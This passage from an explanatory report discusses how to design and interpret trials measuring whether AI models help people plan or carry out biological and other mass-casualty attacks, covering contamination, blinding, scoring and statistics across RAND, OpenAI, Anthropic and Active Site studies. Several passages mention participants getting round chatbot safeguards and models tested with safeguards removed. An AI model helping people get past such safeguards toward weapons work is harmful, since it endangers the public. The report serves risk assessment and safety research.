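Both usually make the measured uplift too small. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people in the control group use a chatbot and benefit from it as much as the AI group does on average. The control group's success rate becomes

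0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 60% = 49.5%

The measured uplift falls from 15 points to 10.5. Its 95% confidence interval now runs from about −3 to 24 points, so the result, which was only just statistically significant, no longer is. The organiser would need about twice as many people to regain the original precision relative to the size of the effect, since 1/0.7² ≈ 2.

If the organiser knows that 30% of the control group used AI, dividing 10.5 by 0.7 recovers the true figure of 15, provided the people who cheated would gain as much from a chatbot as everyone else. They may gain more, because people probably cheat when they are stuck. In the worst case, the chatbot makes the difference for 15 people in the control group, and all 15 are among the 30 who cheat. The control group then succeeds 60% of the time and the measured uplift is zero, which is still zero after dividing by 0.7.

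Underestimating uplift in a productivity study might lead a company to reject a useful tool, while in a misuse study it could make a dangerous model look harmless. Contamination can also hide negative effects, because if AI makes people worse at a task, control participants who use it do worse too.

### Keeping AI out, and the limits of trying

The specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described several remedies for AI use in the control group. Researchers can supply restricted laptops or block AI sites on the network, as Hong and colleagues did in the 153-person laboratory trial. They can monitor the control group and remove people who break the rules, or let participants admit to using AI after the study without penalty. They can also keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places.

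*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) shows how researchers can keep groups separate outside a laboratory. The researchers tested AI-written messages meant to encourage dormitory residents to conserve resources. They assigned friends who enrolled together to the same group, recruited at most one person per room, and didn't tell participants that other groups existed until the end of the study. These steps make it less likely that people will discuss the messages across groups, or that those without the AI messages will resent missing out and lose interest. Concealment is harder when the task is to use a chatbot, since people in the control group may guess that others have access to one.

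Blocks work best in short, supervised sessions. At home, a participant with a restricted laptop can still use their own phone, and a list of blocked sites covers only the AI tools the researchers know about. Strict blocks can also remove help that real users would have. If researchers ban forums and messaging to keep AI out, control participants can't use them to ask other people for help, and the measured uplift may be too large instead of too small.

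Removing people who admit to cheating, or whom the researchers catch, also undoes part of the random assignment. Suppose that only 6 of the 30 cheaters in the bicycle trial would have succeeded without a chatbot. Of the 70 people left in the control group, 39 succeed, or 56%, and the uplift appears to be about 4 points instead of 15. If the cheaters had been the keenest and most able participants, removing them would have made the uplift look too large. It is safer to report the result for everyone in their assigned groups, then show how much it changes under different assumptions about the cheaters. An amnesty still helps with this by giving the researchers an estimate, though probably a low one, of how many people cheated.

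Stronger incentives have a similar drawback. Researchers studying misuse want participants to try hard, as a real attacker would, and a cash prize for success is an obvious motivator. But the prize also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues note that contamination may be less of a problem when participants have little reason to perform well. Researchers learn less from such participants, however, about what a determined person could do. Several of the interviewees preferred incentives for following the rules to relying on surveillance alone. The organiser of the bicycle trial could, for example, pay one bonus for fixing the gears and another for staying off AI, but would still need a way to check who had earned the second.

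## Who takes part and which AI system they are given

Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the people whose gains from AI matter most. Terrorists would not volunteer, and no ethics board would let researchers coach them. Researchers therefore recruit stand-ins, and the uplift they measure depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the attackers of concern, how well they use AI, and which AI system they are given.

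### What volunteers can stand in for

Knowledge is the easiest trait to match, because researchers can check a volunteer's education and experience, but studies define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant science but excluded anyone with a degree in it. They set no minimum for the nuclear scenario, which involved smuggling material rather than producing it. A history student who had never studied biology could have joined Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial but not the biological part of Gupta and colleagues' study. A biology student who had spent a summer growing cells could probably have joined only the latter.

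Motive is much harder to match. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a one-page profile of a fictional attacker, covering his life history, radicalisation and aims, and had them write their plans in the first person. But reading a profile can't make participants share the attacker's aims. Hong and colleagues paid an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and their participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Paid volunteers may give up on a problem that a fanatic would keep working on, but many fanatics would attend fewer sessions.

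Participants also have limited time. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs six hours to write a plan from scratch. They told graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and asked them not to penalise brief bullet points if the plan covered the necessary steps. This corrects for hurried writing, but not for what a planner would have discovered with more time. The laboratory trial gave participants much longer, 156 hours over eight weeks, but did not let them study the tasks at home.

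A written exercise can easily simulate a budget. Gupta and colleagues set one of $7,500 for most scenarios and $75,000 for the nuclear one. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials for their laboratory study, so participants didn't have to obtain them without arousing suspicion.

Volunteers also obey rules that attackers would ignore. Hong and colleagues barred both groups from posting on forums or sending messages, but an attacker could write to a scientist under a false identity. Like any ban on outside help, this rule may make the measured uplift too large, but it could also make the measured uplift too small if AI would help attackers write more convincing lies.

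James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that researchers specify the attacker they have in mind before a study begins. He lists six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list omits motive, which may be the biggest difference between volunteers and attackers.

A volunteer working alone can at best represent a lone attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on what they learn. Insiders can get around a laboratory's checks. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more, but a modest gain could matter more in the hands of specialists with advanced laboratories. The paper recommends reporting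 uplift separately for each kind of user. Students can't represent all of them. For example, a trial with undergraduates would not have shown whether Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, which Zhang notes Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026.

### The dispute over novices and experts

The largest misuse studies so far have tested people without expertise, partly because they lack the skills AI might supply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, even defines "real uplift" as raising a naïve person's practical skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task. This definition excludes gains by experts, even if AI makes them twice as effective.

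The other reason is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would start an epidemic if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 potential attackers. If 200,000 people there have doctorates in biology, and they are as likely as anyone else to want to start an epidemic, the expected number of potential attackers among them is 0.2.

Critics reply that trained people will reach dangerous capability before novices do. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and may already work in a laboratory. A model that can't guide a novice through a long procedure may still be able to help a specialist solve the one problem holding them back. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will recognise the danger late.

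Past cases partly support the critics. The biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, included people with graduate training. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum's biological attacks failed, which suggests trained people can also lack something AI might supply.

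The numbers don't settle the dispute. Suppose AI raises each novice attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and each expert's from 10% to 20%. In the example above, the expected number of successful attacks rises by

- novices: 300 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.027
- experts: 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.02

The experts and novices add about the same risk, but a trial could detect only the experts' gain, because that would take about 200 experts in each arm, while detecting the novices' gain would take more than 100,000 per arm. Researchers who study novices therefore have to use easier tasks or score separate steps, and then judge what success on those means for a whole attack. The calculation also assumes that potential attackers act alone, whereas a group like Aum can recruit the experts it needs.

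Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding people with more training. The first is that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. That is doubtful in a randomised trial, because experts would raise the scores of both groups, and if they had little left to learn, the average uplift would shrink. Their second, better reason is that most developers' safety policies are concerned with whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. This explains why a novice study suits those policies, but it doesn't show that the policies focus on the right people.

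A more practical defence of novice studies is that expert trials are harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success in novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and that such work needs closer oversight. METR still wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now. So far, experts have taken part mainly in studies that score written plans and answers, such as OpenAI's early planning study, which recruited 50 experts and 50 students.

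Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but this variation makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose AI adds 8 points to everyone's score. If novices' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need about 25 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 100 experts in each group.

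A crossover design reduces the number of experts needed by comparing each expert with herself. She does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half the experts start with AI. If experts' scores on the two tasks are closely related (a correlation of 0.75), about 25 experts in total would be enough instead of 200. But it is hard to find two tasks that are equally difficult yet different enough that what she learns from the AI on one doesn't help her with the other.

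### Skill at using AI

Participants in the bicycle trial might get different amounts of help from the same chatbot. One might photograph the gears and ask which screw to turn, while another might type "my bike is broken" and get a page of general advice. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a system's best performance. METR describes the result of a trial like Hong and colleagues' as the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

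Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use before randomly assigning them to groups, so the training itself could not explain a difference between the groups. It covered prompting, errors and the use of images, with general examples rather than the study's own tasks. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image during the eight weeks, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy.

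It is unclear how much using the models better would have helped participants. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), but this result is compatible with heavier use helping a great deal or doing some harm. People may also ask a chatbot more questions because they are stuck, which would hide a benefit.

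Experience with AI can also distort the results of a small trial if the groups differ in it by chance. Suppose 10 of 20 participants use chatbots every day. Simple random assignment to two equal groups will put at least 7 of those 10 in the same group about 18% of the time. With 100 daily users among 200 participants, a split of 70 to 30 or worse would almost never happen. Researchers can prevent the problem by stratifying, which means grouping people by experience and randomizing separately within each level. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance experience across their three groups. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, and relied on the training and the larger sample to even out other differences.

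Researchers must also decide how skilled the participants should be. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often fail to distinguish how well participants do with AI now from how well they would do if a developer released the model and they then spent a few years getting better at using AI. The second question usually matters more for safety. Another interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning.

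A trial with ordinary users measures how much AI helps people now. To estimate how much the same model could help them in the future, researchers can recruit people who already use AI heavily, train participants for weeks instead of hours, or give them software built around the model. These methods only approximate future use, because nobody has spent years practising with a model that is about to come out. Estimates of future use matter most for open-weight models, because people can keep learning to use them and building tools around them long after the developer has lost control of them.

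### Specifying the AI system

"Access to AI" describes a treatment much less precisely than the drug and dose reported in a drug trial. Two people using the same model may get different help if only one can use it to search the web or run code, or if the developer has changed the hidden instructions that steer its replies. A useful description of the treatment therefore includes the model version, tools, instructions and safety settings.

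Safety settings can change whether a study finds uplift. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, so their trial came closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what a member of the public would have got from them. If a study finds no uplift with safeguards on, the model could have been unable to help or could have refused, and a refusal gives no protection once attackers find a way around it. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before release and found material uplift in the radiological domain. After they added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

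An attacker might prefer to download an open-weight model and retrain it for the attack. To simulate this, researchers have to decide how much computing power, data and expertise to assume the attacker has. These assumptions could affect the result as much as the choice of model, so it makes sense to fix them before the trial.

Researchers must also choose whether to give participants one model or several. Gupta and colleagues tested a single model, which suits a developer deciding about its own product. Zhang and colleagues let novices use several models at will for up to 13 hours. This setup is closer to how a determined person would behave, but researchers can't tell from the result how much any one model contributed, so a developer couldn't use it to work out what withholding its own model would achieve.

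### When the model changes during the study

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described planning an experiment with public models that could run code and install software. One of these models later began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

The comparison can still be fair if the AI system is updated during the trial. Suppose that in the bicycle trial both groups take part over the same two months, and an update halfway through makes the chatbot worse. In the AI group, 70% succeed before the update and 50% after it, while the control group stays at 45%. The average uplift is 15 points, which is a valid estimate of the effect of having that chatbot during those months. But it doesn't describe either version, because the old one added 25 points and the new one adds 5.

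Suppose the organiser tests beginners before the update and experienced cyclists after it. If the beginners gain more, the reason may be the chatbot version they used rather than their inexperience. Testing the AI group in spring and the control group in autumn also biases the comparison, because researchers can't separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed in between. Paskov and colleagues also warn that participants may have different versions at the same time if a company introduces an update gradually.

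In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues added new models as they came out. Participants in the AI group had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The control group worked during the same weeks without AI, so the comparison remained fair. The researchers estimated the effect of access to that summer's leading models, including improvements, rather than the effect of GPT-5.

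The interviewees propose that developers guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version of a model for the length of a study. This would make the result easier to interpret and repeat, but the model may be out of date by the time the researchers publish.

### Expectations and blinding

In many drug trials, patients don't know whether they have received the drug or an inactive pill. This is called blinding, and it prevents expectations from differing between the groups. In a study of AI uplift, participants can't be blinded this way because they notice whether they have a chatbot. Those who get one may try harder because they expect to succeed, or relax because they expect the AI to do the work. Those who don't may feel cheated and give up early.

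In Hong and colleagues' surveys, people in the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Yet the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout. This is mild evidence that the control group didn't give up, though it relies on people's own accounts.

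Whether the effect of participants' expectations counts as an error depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to give its staff an assistant may want to include any extra enthusiasm, because the staff will know they have the assistant. Someone trying to isolate what the model can do would want to exclude that enthusiasm.

When both groups have an AI, researchers can partially blind the study by hiding which model each group is using. Gupta and colleagues gave their model a false name, "FarSite". That kept participants from being swayed by the developer's reputation, but the control group still knew they had no model.

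Blinding the graders is easier, and it removes a different bias. A grader who expects AI to help may score a doubtful plan too generously if she knows a chatbot contributed to it. Gupta and colleagues did not tell their graders which plans had AI help, and they removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Hong and colleagues labelled laboratory samples with codes, mixed the two groups' samples before testing, and kept the analysts from knowing who had AI. After the study, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because they had provided only a small amount of plasmid (the DNA used to make the virus). They did not yet know which group was which, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either.

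Blind grading doesn't prevent participants' own expectations from affecting the results. If people in the AI group worked harder because they felt lucky, their plans would be better, and an unbiased grader would score them higher. Graders of written work may also not stay blind, because AI-written prose often has a recognisable style even after someone has deleted every mention of a chatbot. Researchers can check this by asking graders to guess which plans involved AI. If the graders guess right much more often than chance, their scores may still reflect their opinion of AI.

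## Studies that score written plans and answers

Most misuse studies ask volunteers to write something, such as a plan, a laboratory procedure or a set of answers. This is a proxy task, a safer substitute for the task of real concern. It can cover stages of an attack that nobody could safely rehearse, and it usually takes far less time than the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues scheduled in the laboratory. Its main weakness is that someone can describe a procedure correctly but be unable to carry it out.

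### From a scenario to a score

In a paper version of the bicycle trial, participants would write repair instructions without touching a bicycle. The organiser would first choose a scenario, specifying the bicycle, the fault, the tools and the time available, and then split the repair into parts, such as finding the fault, choosing the right screw, adjusting it and testing the gears. A mechanic would write a scoring guide listing what a correct answer to each part contains and how many points it earns. Other mechanics would then grade the instructions without knowing who had the chatbot.

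Two biological studies from early 2024 gave participants different kinds of tasks. In RAND's experiment, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), each team wrote a complete attack plan for one of four scenarios. Each scenario described the aims, target and resources of imaginary attackers, who ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), each participant did five separate tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

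Separate tasks are easier to score because each can have a correct answer. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote OpenAI's tasks and a detailed scoring guide based on ideal answers. One expert graded the responses without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second confirmed the grades, and an AI grader provided a third check. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete method. But this also meant that participants didn't have to make the stages fit together, which could be the hardest part of a real plan.

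RAND's judges could assess whether a whole plan was coherent, but they had no ideal answer to compare it with. Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), each within their own field. They then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score and then the judge with the highest explained their scores, and after a discussion they all scored the plan again. This process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference RAND found between teams with and without AI.

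The length of an answer can also affect its score. OpenAI scored answers separately for accuracy (whether they included the key steps) and completeness (whether they included the details), and it warns that the completeness scores may partly reflect writing habits. A chatbot produces long lists of details, while a person searching the web may find the same details but not write them all down. In Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling both groups to write down everything they would need, or by limiting the length of answers.

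### Averages and critical errors

A plan can get a high score and still fail. In the paper bicycle trial, for example, a participant might get nine out of ten steps right but say to turn the wrong screw. The instructions may score 90%, but following them wouldn't fix the gears. A critical error is a mistake that would make the whole plan fail even if everything else were right.

How much a critical error lowers a plan's score depends on how researchers combine the scores for its parts. Suppose judges score two plans, rating each plan's four parts from 1 to 9. Plan A has three excellent parts and one hopeless one, while Plan B is mediocre throughout.

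| Way of combining the scores | Plan A (9, 9, 9, 1) | Plan B (6, 6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Geometric mean | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Lowest part | 1 | 6 |

RAND combined its biology and operations scores using the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A low score pulls this down further than it would an ordinary average. One team with a chatbot scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because the biological details in its plan were sparse, confusing or wrong. The ordinary average would be 2.88, and the geometric mean is √(4.50 × 1.25) = 2.37. OpenAI's scoring guide used a different method, giving participants who missed a basic step no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task.

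Both methods still give some credit to a plan that can't work. Researchers can also count the critical errors in each plan, or the number of plans that have none. These measures can change much faster than the average score. Suppose a plan has 20 essential steps and a participant has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Average share of steps correct | Share of plans with every step correct |
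|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An AI that raised the average score from 90% to 95% would triple the number of flawless plans, even though it would look only slightly helpful. By the same calculation, nearly nine in ten plans can fail in a group that averages 90%.

Experts who count the critical errors in a plan may disagree about which mistakes are critical. Someone attempting the task might also notice a critical error and correct it, so a plan that contains one isn't necessarily harmless. Even a plan with no critical errors may not work, because it may leave out manual skills that graders take for granted.

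### When AI helps with only one route

Researchers usually choose the scenario for their participants, so a study can understate the uplift available to an attacker, who can choose how to attack. Suppose there are four routes to the same harm, and an unaided novice has a 1% chance of success on each. AI makes no difference on three of them but raises the chance on the fourth to 10%. Researchers who test one route at random have a three-in-four chance of finding no uplift. If they test all four, they will find an average rise from 1% to 3.25%. An attacker who picks the best route, perhaps by asking the AI which one it is, has a 10% chance.

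Gupta and colleagues found that people with access to their model wrote materially better plans in only one of the four CBRN domains. Routes to an attack can also differ within a single domain. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their four scenarios don't cover the full range of biological threats, and that real attacks have often differed from those that experts predicted. One of their teams found a way around some of the hardest biological problems, spent its time on the rest of the plan, and earned the highest score of the 12 main teams. The team could not have done this if RAND had set a fixed list of biological tasks, as OpenAI did.

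A finding of no uplift applies only to the routes that researchers tested. Letting participants choose their own route is more realistic, but it makes plans harder to compare, because a team that picks an easy route may outscore a more capable team that picks a hard one.

### Two inconclusive studies

In RAND's main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The plans averaged 3.52 out of 9 without AI and 3.30 with it. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use.

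RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so AI could have improved the plans by about 0.8 points without the study detecting it. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points. They would probably have needed about 20 times as many, since the number of teams needed grows with the inverse square of the effect (1/0.22² ≈ 20).

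The teams' abilities varied much more than this. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with chatbots. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or AI, came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The other team, whose members were skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24, though only four judges graded its plan and they skipped the group discussion. It succeeded mainly by carefully reading academic papers, not by using the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI.

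The researchers also conclude that the chatbots of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack. The scores from 12 teams are too imprecise to establish that. The chat logs are better evidence, because the researchers found nothing in them that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. But one of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, so the result provides little evidence of what it could have contributed without safeguards.

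OpenAI's study included 50 experts, who were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. The table shows the average gains from GPT-4 on 10-point scales.

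| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant. GPT-4 didn't save time, and participants with and without it found the tasks about equally difficult. OpenAI also treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences weren't significant either.

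The experts gained more than the students, but they also had a more compliant model, while the students spent a good deal of time trying to get round the safeguards. The experts' larger gains may therefore mean that AI helps experts more than novices, or they may be due to the difference in models. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed some experts with the standard model or some students with the more compliant one.

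### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Whether the experts' gain in accuracy counts as statistically significant depends on OpenAI's statistical method. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the usual 5% level would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

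OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if its p-value were below 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without a correction.

There is a good case that the correction was too strict. Total accuracy is the obvious measure of whether people could produce correct instructions, and it seems odd for the evidence of a gain to weaken because OpenAI also asked participants how difficult they found the tasks. The comparisons also overlap, since people who write accurate answers tend to write complete ones. The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which false alarms never coincide, so it is stricter than necessary when they often do.

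The correction also makes real effects much easier to miss. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting some effect at the 5% level, using one-sided tests like OpenAI's, which check only for improvement. At the 0.1% level, that chance falls to about 27%, and getting it back to 80% would take two and a half times as many participants. OpenAI points out that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, which might lead only to more tests.

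The argument for the correction is that people can always find a reason to prefer whichever measure came out significant. If the students' completeness scores had risen most, someone could have argued that completeness was the obvious measure, because an attacker needs every detail. One-sided tests also make it easier to find an improvement, since they don't split the 5% significance level between gains and losses. Dropping the correction after seeing the data would make a false alarm even more likely.

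Researchers can avoid most of this dispute by naming one main outcome before the study begins, testing it without a correction, and treating the other comparisons as supporting evidence. In OpenAI's case, the uncorrected result is some evidence that an unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts write more accurate answers, but not that the gain was dangerous. OpenAI said it didn't know how large an increase would be meaningful, and a smaller p-value would not have resolved that.

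### Novices with AI compared with AI alone

The study by Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and gave people much more time, up to 13 hours for the longest task. It used six sets of written biology questions and two sets of longer biology tasks. Ten people without scientific training, including graduates in English, film and sociology, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with AI or without it.

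After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. This is a large gain, and means that novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often. The paper presents its main result, 4.16, as how many times more accurate novices were with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio. The low percentages partly reflect strict marking, since partly correct answers earned no credit on three of the question sets.

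Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight question sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three sets that had expert scores. However, novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each of these questions and experts only 15 to 30, so AI may not be the only reason novices outscored experts.

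The exception was the long virology design task, which most resembled planning. People with AI scored 53.4% on it and people without AI scored 58.2%, a difference that wasn't significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI helped little because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. That is plausible, but the study's strongest evidence of uplift still comes from answering questions rather than putting a plan together.

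The table compares novices using AI with models working alone on four of the question sets. It gives the models' average and best scores where Zhang and colleagues report them separately.

| Question set | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

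On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored about half as well as the AI alone, a synergy ratio of 0.51. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI did better than any model alone, with a ratio of 1.32. That result is less reliable because data collection for this set ended early, after participants found questions online.

Distrust of the AI may explain part of the gap. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check its output, and about half were unsure what to believe when comparing answers from different models. A novice who checks an answer but can't tell whether it is right may replace a good answer with a bad one. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Both groups were also overconfident. When participants were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without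 it.

For a developer, the gap means that a result from novices is not an upper limit on what the model can help someone do. The AI's own score isn't the limit either, because the researchers had already written the questions, and someone making a plan has to work out what to ask. Copying is also riskier for a novice in a plan than in a test, because one wrong step could make the plan fail, while a wrong test answer loses one point.

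Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use at all. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support, because many of the questions may have resembled ordinary biology questions, and answering those isn't necessarily a failure to block a dangerous request.

### Anthropic's trials

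Anthropic has run plan-writing trials on several Claude models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide covering the main steps.

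Two days is more realistic than the half-hour people spent on each of OpenAI's tasks, but each group had only nine people. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift among novices. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4 and released the model with stricter safeguards.

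Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates worked out a detailed laboratory procedure on paper, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In another virology trial, run in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, experts averaged 64% of the available points with the model and 37% with only the internet, a ratio of 1.73.

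The lower ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview was less helpful than Opus 4.5, because the ceiling on each ratio depends on its control group's score. For Mythos Preview, the ceiling was only 2.7. The ranking reverses when the models are compared by the average number of critical errors per plan, which the trial called "critical failures". *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety tests in the Mythos Preview system card, gives these averages. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many plans would have no critical failures if the failures were scattered at random. The share would then be e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number per plan.

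| Model | Average critical failures | Estimated share of plans with none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.4% (1 in 270) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.1% (1 in 735) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1.4% (1 in 74) |

From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the average number of failures fell by less than a quarter, but the estimated share of flawless plans rose almost fourfold. The real shares may be higher, because failures probably cluster in the plans of weaker participants and leave more of the other plans with none. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete procedure, but this offers limited reassurance, because even if the true share were 1.4%, a trial with 30 people using the model would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none.

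Anthropic also had people plan a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos Preview. According to *CB Threat Models*, part of the same summary, expert graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out. To decide whether the model made a large difference to a single plan, a grader has to guess what the same person would have written without it. Comparing the average scores of groups with and without the model avoids that guess, but could hide one participant whom the model helped a great deal.

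The judgments have become harder as models have improved. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and to have independent groups assess the risk.

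## Hands-on laboratory trials and what a null result shows

The surest way to find out whether people can carry out a procedure, and not just describe it, is to let them try. Hong and colleagues ran by far the largest published trial of this kind at Active Site, an American nonprofit that studies AI in biology. They found no significant difference on the main outcome, which statisticians call a null result. It is easy to mistake this for evidence that AI doesn't help.

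### How Active Site ran its trial

From late June to late August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group, which could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control group, which could use only the internet.

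Participants worked alone on five tasks resembling stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus, and measuring a sample of RNA (a molecule similar to DNA). The middle three were the core tasks. The virus was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

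Before the participants started, Hong and colleagues publicly registered their main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. They registered the full analysis plan during the trial, before they learned who had AI. Because few people were succeeding, they replaced their original statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which remains accurate when numbers are small. The change isn't suspicious, because they made it without knowing which group was ahead. The scientists who scored the samples also didn't know who had AI.

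The researchers blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. That is little contamination for an eight-week trial, although others may have used AI without reporting it. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Another 25 participants, from both groups, left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, which preserved the benefit of random assignment.

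### The results

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

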